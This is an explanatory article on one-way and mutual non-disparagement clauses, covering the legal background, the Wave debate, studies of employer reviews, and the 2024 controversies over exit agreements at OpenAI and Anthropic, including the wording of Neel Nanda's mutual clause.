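# Mutual and one-way non-disparagement clauses at AI labs

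## How non-disparagement clauses work, and how they were judged before 2024

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids negative statements about a party, usually including true statements and opinions. A one-way clause binds only the employee, while a mutual clause also binds the company not to disparage the employee. Such clauses are common in American business, mostly in severance agreements, which give a departing worker money or other benefits in return for promises. They became controversial in AI safety in 2024, after the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, had used them. Former employees are among the few outsiders who know how such a company tests its systems and whether it keeps its safety commitments, so if they have agreed not to criticize it, hardly anyone else can inform the public.

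Most American employees work "at will", and an employer who dismisses them often owes nothing beyond the pay they have already earned, so companies usually offer severance in exchange for something. Leonhardt (2023), in *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, reported that during that winter's tech layoffs Twitter was offering up to three months of pay and benefits, and Salesforce up to five. To collect such a package, workers usually have to give up their right to sue and promise not to speak ill of the company. Amy Spurling, who runs a company that sells software to personnel departments, told Leonhardt that she had never seen such an agreement without a promise not to disparage the company, and that the company has to offer compensation to get a signature.

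This is why someone who resigns often has nothing to sign. The company owes them no severance, and they have fewer grounds to sue because they chose to leave, so the company has little to gain from an agreement and no payment to offer for one. The exception is when the company finds other leverage, as OpenAI did when it put at risk its staff's vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned.

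A non-disparagement clause can forbid more than defamation law does. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so truth is a complete defence and opinions do not count, whereas the contract itself defines what counts as disparagement. Natalie Groot, who represents employers at an American law firm, explains in Mintz's *Disparage Me Not* that she drafts these clauses broadly to cover opinions as well as facts. Saying that someone is, "in my opinion", a bad manager is not defamation but may still breach the contract. The Mintz lawyers treat this breadth as the purpose of the clause, while critics object to it. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) called a "web of silence" overkill when employers can already sue over lies.

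A non-disparagement clause also differs from a confidentiality clause, which forbids disclosing information, whether flattering or not, and may cover the contract's own terms. If a former researcher reads a lab's published safety report and writes that the testing looks careless, she has disparaged the company without revealing a secret. She has not defamed it either, if the criticism is true or is plainly an opinion.

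### What makes a clause strong or weak

Sidley's *U.S. Employers Need to Reconsider Use of Confidentiality and Nondisparagement Provisions* (2023) reproduces a fair example of a strong one-way clause, from a Michigan hospital's severance agreement. The clause bound only the employee, who agreed not to make statements to the hospital's staff or to the general public "which could disparage or harm the image of Employer". It also covered statements about the parent company, affiliates, officers, directors, employees and agents, and it applied "at all times hereafter", meaning for life.

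The duration and reach of a non-disparagement clause are easy to read from its text, but the pressure to sign also depends on what the company offers or threatens. Employees who turn down severance forgo new money, whereas those who stand to lose equity are defending property they already have, so the pressure on them to sign is much stronger. A clause may also be concealed, meaning that the signer may not reveal its existence, usually because a confidentiality clause covers the whole agreement. Listeners who know that a former employee is bound by a non-disparagement clause can discount that person's silence or praise, but they have no reason to do so when the clause is concealed.

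A non-disparagement clause is tolerable mainly because of its exceptions, the kinds of speech it expressly permits. Leonhardt reports that non-disparagement agreements usually don't bar people from speaking about systemic discrimination or illegal conduct. But much of what the public might want to know about a company is legal, and an exception for reports to a regulator doesn't allow someone to tell a newspaper the same thing.

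Lawsuits are rare. Groot had found only two recent Massachusetts cases that awarded damages for disparagement, one of around $10,000 and one closer to $100,000, and she says breaches are hard to prove. Omar Ochoa, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told Leonhardt that monitoring and suing most workers would cost the company too much, so the agreement serves as a deterrent. Groot agrees, and imagines a former employee at a networking event who remembers the contract and holds back a remark. She thinks this is probably a good thing. Her example also illustrates a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful or useful speech for fear of consequences, whether or not anyone sues.

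### Why employees ask for mutual terms

Advisers often tell departing employees to ask for a mutual clause. Spurling, a personnel executive and not a lawyer, calls it "a very reasonable ask" because if the worker agrees not to disparage the company, the company should agree to the same. The company's promise is valuable to a dismissed employee, who needs references and has a reputation to protect in a small industry.

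A mutual clause protects the employee less than it appears to. Groot says departing employees regularly ask her clients to "make it mutual", and she advises those clients never to promise that "the company will not disparage" anyone. A company acts through all of its staff, so an intern who doesn't know about the contract could put the company in breach by gossiping in a bar. She prefers a promise that the company will instruct certain people, listed by name, not to disparage the employee. If one of them does so anyway, the company is not in breach, because it promised only to give the instruction. For a senior executive, she will sometimes let a chief executive or finance chief take on the obligation directly.

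The employee also has trouble finding out about a breach. Shen (2024), an attorney, points out in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that a rejected job applicant may never learn that a bad reference was the cause. The witnesses still work for the company and may be under confidentiality clauses themselves. A mutual clause can therefore bind one identifiable person completely while hardly restricting a large organisation. Shen concludes that employees do better when nobody is bound, since they can then at least answer back.

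### Legal limits

In the United States, the most general limit on non-disparagement clauses comes from labour law. In *McLaren Macomb*, the case about the Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board ruled in February 2023 that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with overbroad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms, whether or not the employee signs or the employer ever enforces them (Thompson Coburn, 2026). An administrative judge had found the hospital's terms lawful under an older, laxer test because they were voluntary, applied only to workers whose jobs had ended and did not affect benefits those workers had already accrued, according to the Sixth Circuit's 2024 appeal ruling, *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*.

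The Board has not overturned the decision. In February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew a memorandum that had interpreted the decision broadly, but, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) notes, such memoranda do not bind the Board. On 7 April 2026 the Board applied the precedent again, to a telecom retailer's clause that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026) describes as expressly meant to be "as broad as possible". Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* attributes the result to the lack of the three votes that the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent.

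That obstacle disappeared in August 2026, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reports that the decision is on the current general counsel's list of precedents to challenge. The new majority's first reversal, in September, concerned the discipline of workers who lose their temper on picket lines, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *McLaren Macomb* therefore still stood at that point, but its prospects were poor. A reversal might still leave some non-disparagement clauses unlawful, because in a brief hosted by NLRB Research, the general counsel asks the Board to overturn the decision and, in the same case, to hold a non-disparagement provision unlawful.

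Even if applied in full, the decision would protect only some staff and some speech at an AI lab. It covers non-supervisory employees, not managers. It rests on employees' right to act together over pay, benefits and working conditions, and a warning that a product may endanger the public is not obviously about any of those.

Other rules protect particular disclosures. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the Commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so. The rule does not cover an interview about the same facts. California goes further for conduct at work. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had left Pinterest under a nondisclosure agreement, campaigned for a wider law there and told Hey SoCal in *‘It Really Is A Gag Order’* (2021): "If Pinterest decided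 to sue me, I would be bankrupted." The bill passed, and since 2022 a non-disparagement clause in a Californian severance agreement has had to include an express exception for discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which is a report that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest about matters such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The Act protects reports to the employer or a regulator fairly readily, but protects reports to the press only under stricter conditions.

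None of these rules bans non-disparagement clauses outright. They exempt reports of illegality and danger, or discussion of working conditions, and let the contract govern other speech.

### The argument over Wave

In 2023, people on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, discussed whether a decent employer should use such clauses at all. While discussing another organisation, Jeff Kaufman remarked that agreements against criticising a former employer were depressingly common, and that he knew of one well-regarded organisation that had used them. Lincoln Quirk then identified it as Wave, the mobile-money company he had co-founded. Ruby's *Is the Wave non-disparagement thingy okay?* reproduces the exchange and a long conversation that followed.

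Wave gave severance to people it dismissed or laid off only if they agreed not to say bad things about the company. Quirk defended this by saying that the terms were standard, the severance was fairly generous, and most people preferred to sign. As far as he knew, Wave asked nothing of employees who quit without severance. He thought the clause had prevented some unfair criticism in a few cases, but said the thread was making him consider changes. However, the company decides which criticism is unfair, and the clause prevents fair criticism just as effectively.

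Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, accepted that the terms were probably normal in Silicon Valley but still called the practice terrible because it "filters info and distorts people's judgment". People in this community recommend employers to one another, and some had recommended Wave. If the company pays people with bad experiences to keep quiet, those recommendations become unreliable and nobody can see why. Ruby considered the practice no less harmful for being common, but said that how much to blame Wave might depend on whether anyone had challenged the founders about it.

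Linch, another participant, was less sure. If 99 startups paid former staff not to criticize them and everyone took this for granted, Linch argued, a hundredth that let its former staff talk would draw all the public complaints and look worse than its rivals. Linch found it hard to condemn a company for declining to be the first to change. Ruby replied that a community that prides itself on cooperation has to hold its members to a higher standard than common practice.

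One commenter under Ruby's post defended mutual clauses in particular, comparing them to a promise made in a break-up. The commenter argued that "I won't bad-mouth you and you won't bad-mouth me" lets both people move on without fear of retaliation, and spares them from gathering evidence against each other during the relationship. Another replied that choosing not to speak is different from being forbidden to, and that some conduct is bad enough that the next partner should hear about it. If the clause is secret, the former partner can't even say that a contract prevents them from answering. The reply seems to me the stronger argument.

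 The break-up analogy covers the two people who parted, and leaves out everyone who might come next.

Linch also claimed that the clauses were unenforceable, citing the labour board's ruling of that year. This was too strong, given the ruling's limits, and a commenter pointed out that the clauses might still bind managers. Whether they were enforceable may not have mattered much. Linch recalled that people who had left Leverage Research, an organisation in the same circles, felt bound by a document with no legal force, and Ruby added that people seldom look up what is enforceable and just assume.

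### Evidence from employer reviews

By the time of the Wave argument, economists had already measured some of the silence these agreements cause. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. The laws stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, and California's expressly covered non-disparagement agreements too. The study used millions of reviews that workers posted on Glassdoor between 2015 and mid-2021.

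To separate each law's effect from that of other workplace laws the same states passed at the time, the economists compared reviews before and after the law, between industries where the agreements are common and those where they are rarer, and between the three states and the others. They took the share of workers covered in each industry from a survey of 33,000 workers. It ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. They estimated that ratings fell by 0.270 stars in an industry where every worker had signed. At the average coverage of about 60%, the estimated fall was 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the mean rating of 3.48.

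Sockin and colleagues published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2026, with somewhat larger effects. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), ratings fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the drawbacks section of reviews grew by about 8%, while the section for good points stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide aspects of their identity. The fall in ratings was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings, so the gap between better and worse employers widened. This bears on Linch's hundredth startup, because a good employer is no longer at a disadvantage for going first when a law frees employees at every firm to speak at once.

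The effect also seems to reach the press. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements, affected firms received more news coverage, and more negative coverage, especially about legal issues and social responsibility.

In the 2022 version of the review study, the New Jersey result on its own was not statistically significant, and when the economists assigned the laws to states at random 500 times, 5% of the runs produced a fall at least as large as the real one. They could not observe when misconduct took place, though they give good reasons to think that the laws released old complaints rather than causing new misconduct. They also could not separate confidentiality clauses from non-disparagement clauses. Sockin and colleagues argue that non-disparagement clauses, which protect no trade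 secrets, probably do more harm to outsiders, but they did not measure this.

The study cannot be used to compare mutual and one-way clauses, because its survey recorded whether a worker had signed an agreement but not whether the employer had promised anything in return. The mechanism the economists propose is the worker's own legal risk from speaking, and a company's promise not to disparage the worker does not reduce that risk.

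## OpenAI in 2024: the equity threat and the exception for mutual clauses

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they had led the team that worked on keeping future, more capable AI under control. Leike's first public statement was only "I resigned", and hardly anyone else who had left the company would talk about it. On 17 May Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that one reason was OpenAI's exit agreement, which Piper had seen. It forbade former employees from ever criticizing the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

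Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign. The equity he risked losing was worth about $2 million, according to Time, and he estimated that it made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to give his opinion of the company, which was that he had lost confidence in it to behave responsibly once AI reached human level. He still could not tell everything he knew, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied.

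### How OpenAI got its signatures

Staff had little warning of the non-disparagement clause. To keep their vested equity, they had to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, so even someone who read the terms carefully when hired could assume they would only be waiving claims. But the release OpenAI gave departing staff also contained confidentiality, non-disparagement and non-interference terms.

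On 22 May Vox published the paperwork and reported how OpenAI had used it. In two cases the company gave people seven days to sign long, complex documents. When one of them asked for another week, a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. After another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat and told him he would be shut out of future tender offers. These occasional sales are often the only chance to cash out shares in a private company, so he could have kept his equity but never been able to sell it.

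The key wording appears in aysja's LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024). The confidentiality clause required the employee to keep the whole agreement "completely confidential" forever. The non-disparagement clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Because it listed derogatory statements separately from defamatory ones, true criticism could violate it. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no cap, so a critical blog post could in principle leave its author owing more than they owned.

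The non-interference term was more ambiguous. It barred former employees from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, founders, suppliers and investors, among others. In aysja's reading, it covered almost anything that damaged the business, including its valuation. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under the agreement, objected that it was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The post now includes his objection and an acknowledgment that he may be right. Hilton's reading seems more natural for a term of this kind, but a researcher about to publish an unflattering safety test could not be sure that OpenAI's lawyers would share it.

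### Altman's reply and the release

After Piper's article came out, OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing, and claimed not to have known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

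OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the complaint was about the threat, which could work without being carried out. Altman's claim that he didn't know about it is harder to believe. Vox found his signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that let the company cancel former employees' vested equity and decide who could take part in tender offers. Kwon had signed a letter that set out the 60-day condition in plain language. Executives do sign papers they haven't read, but these governed most of what many employees expected to earn.

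On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The assurance therefore covered people who had refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

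### What the exception for mutual clauses implies

OpenAI gave no reason for the exception in its statement. Neither side can undo a mutual agreement alone, but OpenAI could have given up its right to the former employee's promise. American contract law generally lets a party waive a term that exists for its own benefit, and under California's Civil Code, a written release extinguishes an obligation even if the person released gives nothing new in return. OpenAI would still have been bound by its own promise, which only the employee could waive.

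OpenAI could therefore have sent the same message to everyone, though it would still have been bound not to disparage people who were free to disparage it. A company may reasonably dislike that arrangement, but OpenAI had been imposing the reverse on its own staff. If it wanted both sides free, it could have offered to cancel both promises together. The standard clause also protected others, such as OpenAI's officers, who might claim rights of their own, but the same was true of the one-way clauses that the company did release.

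Mutuality may make a clause harder for an employee to challenge. A contract needs consideration, meaning each side must give something in exchange. Under the standard agreement, departing employees received only the equity they had already earned, so a court might hold that OpenAI gave them nothing new. OpenAI could have replied that the equity had always depended on signing a release. With a mutual clause, the company doesn't need that argument, because its promise not to disparage the employee counts as consideration.

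Who remained bound is less certain. In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the mutual cases included Sutskever and "likely also Anthropic leadership", meaning the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered only those founders and perhaps a few other senior people. Neither cited a contract. Piper is the better source, having spoken to many former employees, but was still inferring that Anthropic's leaders were included.

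### The canaries post

A week after the release, aysja asked in a post how anyone could check that it had happened. The post's title comes from "warrant canaries", statements on some companies' websites that they had never received a secret order to hand over customer data. If such an order arrived, the company could delete the statement, alerting the public without breaking the law. In the post, aysja invited former OpenAI staff who were not bound by a non-disparagement clause to say so publicly. The more of them who did, the more noticeable the others' silence would be.

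aysja estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that over 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported being released. The estimate covers people who might have been asked to sign, so it probably overstates the number who did. Three prominent people on the original list replied that they had never signed: Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute, Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

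The smaller figure is also a poor guide. One commenter who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 was released from the non-disparagement clause and wanted to announce it, but realized that the confidentiality clause still forbade mentioning that the other clause had existed. The commenter had to ask the personnel department for permission. In its emails, OpenAI told some recipients that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Someone in the second group could criticize OpenAI but might not feel free to explain why they had not done so before.

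Piper had better evidence than the public count. About half a dozen former employees whom Piper had interviewed before the release later reported that OpenAI had released them from their non-disparagement terms, as did many others. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive an email, but everyone Piper knew of who wrote to the personnel department obtained a release. Nobody had reported a refusal. This makes it very likely that OpenAI did release ordinary staff, but it is not evidence about people with mutual clauses, whom OpenAI had openly excluded.

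The post's main concern was former employees who now evaluated AI models or worked on AI policy. Its list included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart, though it had no proof that either had signed a non-disparagement agreement. aysja doubted that the public could trust someone to assess a lab they were legally barred from criticizing. Hilton called OpenAI's use of the agreements "highly inappropriate" but thought the worry overstated. He said that officials and evaluators already avoid disparaging companies so they don't seem partisan, and he doubted that disparagement was part of most of these people's jobs. He also thought that suing would have made OpenAI look terrible, so the clause's effect depended on how constrained each person felt, and some may not have noticed it.

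Another commenter replied that this misses half the problem, because outsiders have no good reason to believe an evaluator who swears, even truthfully, that the agreement never influenced their work, and they don't know to ask if the clause is concealed. That seems right to me, for mutual clauses as much as for one-way ones. If anything, an evaluator whom the company has also promised good treatment has one more interest to declare.

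Beth Barnes, who led research at METR and had signed the agreement, doubted that the clause was the main thing keeping people quiet. Barnes had assumed when signing that it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers later advised that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Barnes thought three other factors mattered more. Confidentiality agreements already barred criticism based on what people had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public facts. Labs could also punish critics informally, by cooperating less on research or by making life harder for the critics' friends who still worked there. And many researchers preferred to be neutral experts.

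Barnes thought that labs should not use such clauses at all. Barnes wrote that signing had probably had some effect, because a reputation for keeping agreements would help labs trust METR with confidential information. That motive is likely to be stronger under a mutual clause, where breaking the promise also means letting down someone who made one in return.

Events in 2026 support Barnes's account. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers called the reasons pretexts, and one, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. They warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. All three publicly criticized OpenAI within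 about a week, so a non-disparagement clause evidently did not stop them. The law would probably not have helped them. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), policy specialist Charlie Bullock explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press.

### Did a mutual clause silence Anthropic's founders?

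In May 2024 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested that a lifelong agreement would explain why Anthropic's executives never said anything bad about OpenAI and would not describe the broken promises that had led them to leave. The exception for mutual clauses made this more plausible by giving a reason why Anthropic's founders might still be bound when everyone else was free.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written about OpenAI in terms that such a clause would normally forbid. After the US government struck a deal with OpenAI and moved to drop Anthropic from federal systems, he sent his staff a memo that called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". The memo leaked (Fortune, 2026). If Amodei's terms resembled the standard ones, which covered statements to "any third party", the memo probably breached them. So either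 he was not bound, or he did not expect OpenAI to sue. He later apologised, but people who had sympathised with Anthropic had objected to the memo, and that was reason enough to apologise even if no contract bound him.

The memo concerned a dispute in 2026, though, and Gwern's puzzle was about what the founders had seen at OpenAI years earlier. Their harshest known words about that reached the public second-hand. According to Nolan (2025), Karen Hao's book on OpenAI reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". A mutual clause could explain their public restraint, but so could confidentiality or the ordinary caution of executives who compete with the company they left. Gwern's conjecture remains possible but unproven, and the memo makes it less likely that any such clause still restrains Amodei much.

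Sutskever, whom Piper had named as still bound, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. He confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, as Fortune (2026) reported. His testimony does not show that he was free to speak outside court. Courts generally do not let a private contract block truthful testimony, so he could have had to answer even if a mutual clause still bound him.

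Ordinary staff had more freedom to speak. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to accept a brief that accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to staff about his role in the company's practices. They all spoke voluntarily, which would have put their equity at risk before OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses.

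### The demands that followed

In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to retaliate against such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits. They made no exception for mutual agreements, but a lab could meet their demand and still keep a clause, mutual or one-way, that covered only complaints unrelated to risk.

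The signers also wanted anonymous ways to report concerns, and protection for people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signers made few specific allegations, and suggested that the agreements they had signed to work at the company prevented them from saying more. OpenAI had by then released most former staff from the non-disparagement clause, so any such restriction probably came from confidentiality terms, as Barnes had argued.

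In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. They said that the non-disparagement clause had no exception for reporting securities violations to the Commission, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements made staff waive the financial awards that whistleblowers can earn. The complaint applies equally to mutual clauses, because a company's promise not to disparage an employee does not make it easier for the employee to report violations.

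Later that month, five US senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees. In its written answer, the company pointed to the changes it had made in May, which had left mutual clauses in force.

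## Anthropic in 2024: a mutual clause made public

About six weeks after Piper's article on OpenAI, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had used concealed non-disparagement clauses too. He relied on private information he could not share. He was confident that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about that promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity like OpenAI's, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

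Other readers had little to check this against. A current Anthropic employee replied that their contract had no such clause, but OpenAI's staff could have said the same before May, because they saw the clause only when they left. Someone who had left Anthropic in June 2023 was a better witness, and reported that the company had never offered them such an agreement, so Anthropic did not ask everyone to sign one. Habryka would not say how many people he knew of, or whether his source had broken a contract by talking to him.

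Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied within days from a new, unverified account. Another cofounder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States (LessWrong, *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He said the company had been removing them since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

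If the date is right, Anthropic began its review before Habryka wrote, though only two weeks after the OpenAI story broke. It had not told the public, and one commenter asked why it hadn't in May. The delay mattered because people bound by a concealed clause could hardly raise it themselves. aysja, who had written the canaries post about OpenAI, complained that the reply avoided Habryka's two main charges, that Anthropic had kept the clauses secret and used money to get signatures.

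### The word "unclear"

McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements "were unclear" about whether signers could mention the clause, and that Anthropic regretted this. Habryka thought this looked like "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade signers from mentioning the clause. Neel Nanda, an AI interpretability researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden it. He added that he would not be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about that.

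Both sides could be literally right, since McCandlish said only that some agreements were unclear. Another commenter posted a law firm's severance template whose confidentiality clause covers the "terms and contents" of the agreement, and a signer might wonder whether admitting to a non-disparagement clause reveals a term. Nanda's agreement was clear, because its confidentiality clause covered the agreement's "terms and existence". Calling McCandlish's statement a lie is too strong without evidence that he knew this, but the statement gave readers the false impression that the worst problem was unclear wording.

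### Keeping a promise or enforcing one

Habryka pressed him to clarify. McCandlish answered that Anthropic was claiming only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed a confidential non-disparagement agreement, not that it had never offered one. He added in brackets that the company would honour "all of Anthropic's non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations", such as those "from mutual agreements". Habryka replied that this still did not answer his question, and asked for a plain confirmation.

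The remark in brackets can be read in two ways. Anthropic may have been promising to keep its own side of the agreements by continuing to say nothing bad about former employees, even though they could now reveal that they had signed. Or the mutual agreements may have stayed in force for both sides, so that former employees still had to keep quiet about everything except safety. The first reading fits the words better, because honouring an obligation means doing what one owes, and the obligations in question were Anthropic's. But the comment did not rule out the second, and it came weeks after OpenAI had expressly left mutual clauses out of its release.

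Nanda had asked whether Anthropic meant that it would enforce the old clauses for everything except safety. He wrote that if it thought the clauses were bad for future employees, surely it should free past ones too. Anthropic then released him from both the non-disparagement and the confidentiality terms, but he noted that its position on other employees "remains unclear". A former employee who read the thread could safely mention the clause and could probably publish a safety concern, but could not be sure they were free to call the management poor. Anthropic's fuller written policy came later.

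### What Nanda signed

Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there and received a cash payment under a separation agreement. He had no equity for the company to threaten. He saw "nothing shady" in how Anthropic had treated him, but in hindsight he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining the money. He did not believe he was the person Habryka had in mind and, if he was right, at least two people had signed.

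Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement to Nanda and negotiated some changes for him, though Nanda did not contest the non-disparagement clause. The company recommended this lawyer but would have paid for one he chose himself. Nanda believed this was unusual and gave Anthropic credit for it. It is less unusual than he thought in Britain, whose law his agreement cites. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Britain, says that a settlement agreement is valid only if the worker has had independent advice, and that employers should consider paying for it. The law firm Browne Jacobson finds that many do, commonly contributing £250 to £500 plus tax. The agreement calls Nanda a "Consultant", so the advice requirement may not have applied to him. Either way, Anthropic was generous to pay for a lawyer who negotiated against it.

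He also published the wording of the clause. In it, "each party agrees" not to make or publish "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other party or its directors, officers or employees. Because of the "or", even a true remark breaches the clause if it is disparaging. OpenAI's standard clause covered only statements reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Nanda's has no such limit and applies to both public and private remarks, so on its face it covers a complaint to a friend. The published wording sets no end date.

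The clause is mutual but binds the two sides unequally. Nanda could not disparage Anthropic or its directors, officers and employees, but those people were not parties to the clause and promised him nothing. If a former colleague said at a conference dinner that Nanda had been hard to work with, he would have a claim only if the remark counted as the company's own, as a press release plainly would but gossip might not.

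The confidentiality clause also required both him and Anthropic to keep the agreement's existence secret. It barred them from disclosing the circumstances that led to his departure, apart from some standard exceptions and two narrow ones he had asked for.

The non-disparagement clause had its own exceptions for protected disclosures under British law, reports of crimes to the police and of regulatory breaches to regulators, and participation in any investigation that followed. The first exception gave workers little beyond what British law already guaranteed (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2024). Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, protected disclosures can concern crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage, and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

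Nanda's comments, once he was free to speak, don't fit easily into any of these categories. He said he was still broadly a fan of Anthropic and would have considered going back. His main criticism was that the company was willing to push the frontier of AI capabilities and so worsen the race between labs, and that it had changed its approach since the first version of Claude without setting out a clear public position. He had recommended safety jobs there to several friends, but would be much more hesitant to recommend a team that worked purely on making models more capable.

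This judgment is mild, and Anthropic might never have objected to it. But people deciding whether to work at a lab want to hear this kind of judgment, and for two years he had signed away the right to give it. His recommendations look sincere, since he repeated them after his release. But while the clause was concealed, a friend who heard him praise Anthropic could not have known that a contract forbade him to disparage it.

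### Three clauses compared

Suppose a lab dismisses a researcher, who later writes an essay arguing that the lab released a model after too little testing. The essay relies entirely on the lab's published reports. The researcher also considers going to a regulator, and a reporter asks the lab why it dismissed the researcher. The table applies three clauses to this case. The one-way clause has no written exceptions. The last clause, which is hypothetical, binds both sides, allows either to reveal it, and exempts safety concerns. Answers marked "interpretation" go beyond the plain wording, and a court might disagree with them.

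| | One-way clause | Nanda's mutual clause | Disclosed mutual clause that exempts safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher publishes the essay | Breach if it disparages the lab, even if every word is true | Breach, unless the essay is a protected disclosure, which is doubtful (interpretation) | Allowed, if the essay counts as a safety concern (interpretation). The researcher may tell readers about the clause |
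| Researcher reports the lab to a regulator | The wording may forbid it, but the law may protect the report anyway (interpretation) | Allowed for crimes, regulatory breaches and protected disclosures. Doubtful if the conduct was risky but lawful (interpretation) | Allowed if the report concerns safety (interpretation). Other reports depend on the law |
| Lab tells the reporter why it dismissed the researcher | Allowed, within the limits of defamation law | Breach if disparaging. Even a neutral explanation probably breaks the confidentiality clause (interpretation) | Neutral explanation allowed. Breach if disparaging, unless the lab can use the safety exemption too (interpretation) |

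Mutuality matters only in the bottom row. The essay breaches Nanda's clause just as it breaches the one-way clause, but the exemption for safety permits it. Whether reports to a regulator are allowed also depends on the exceptions and the law, not on what the company promised in return.

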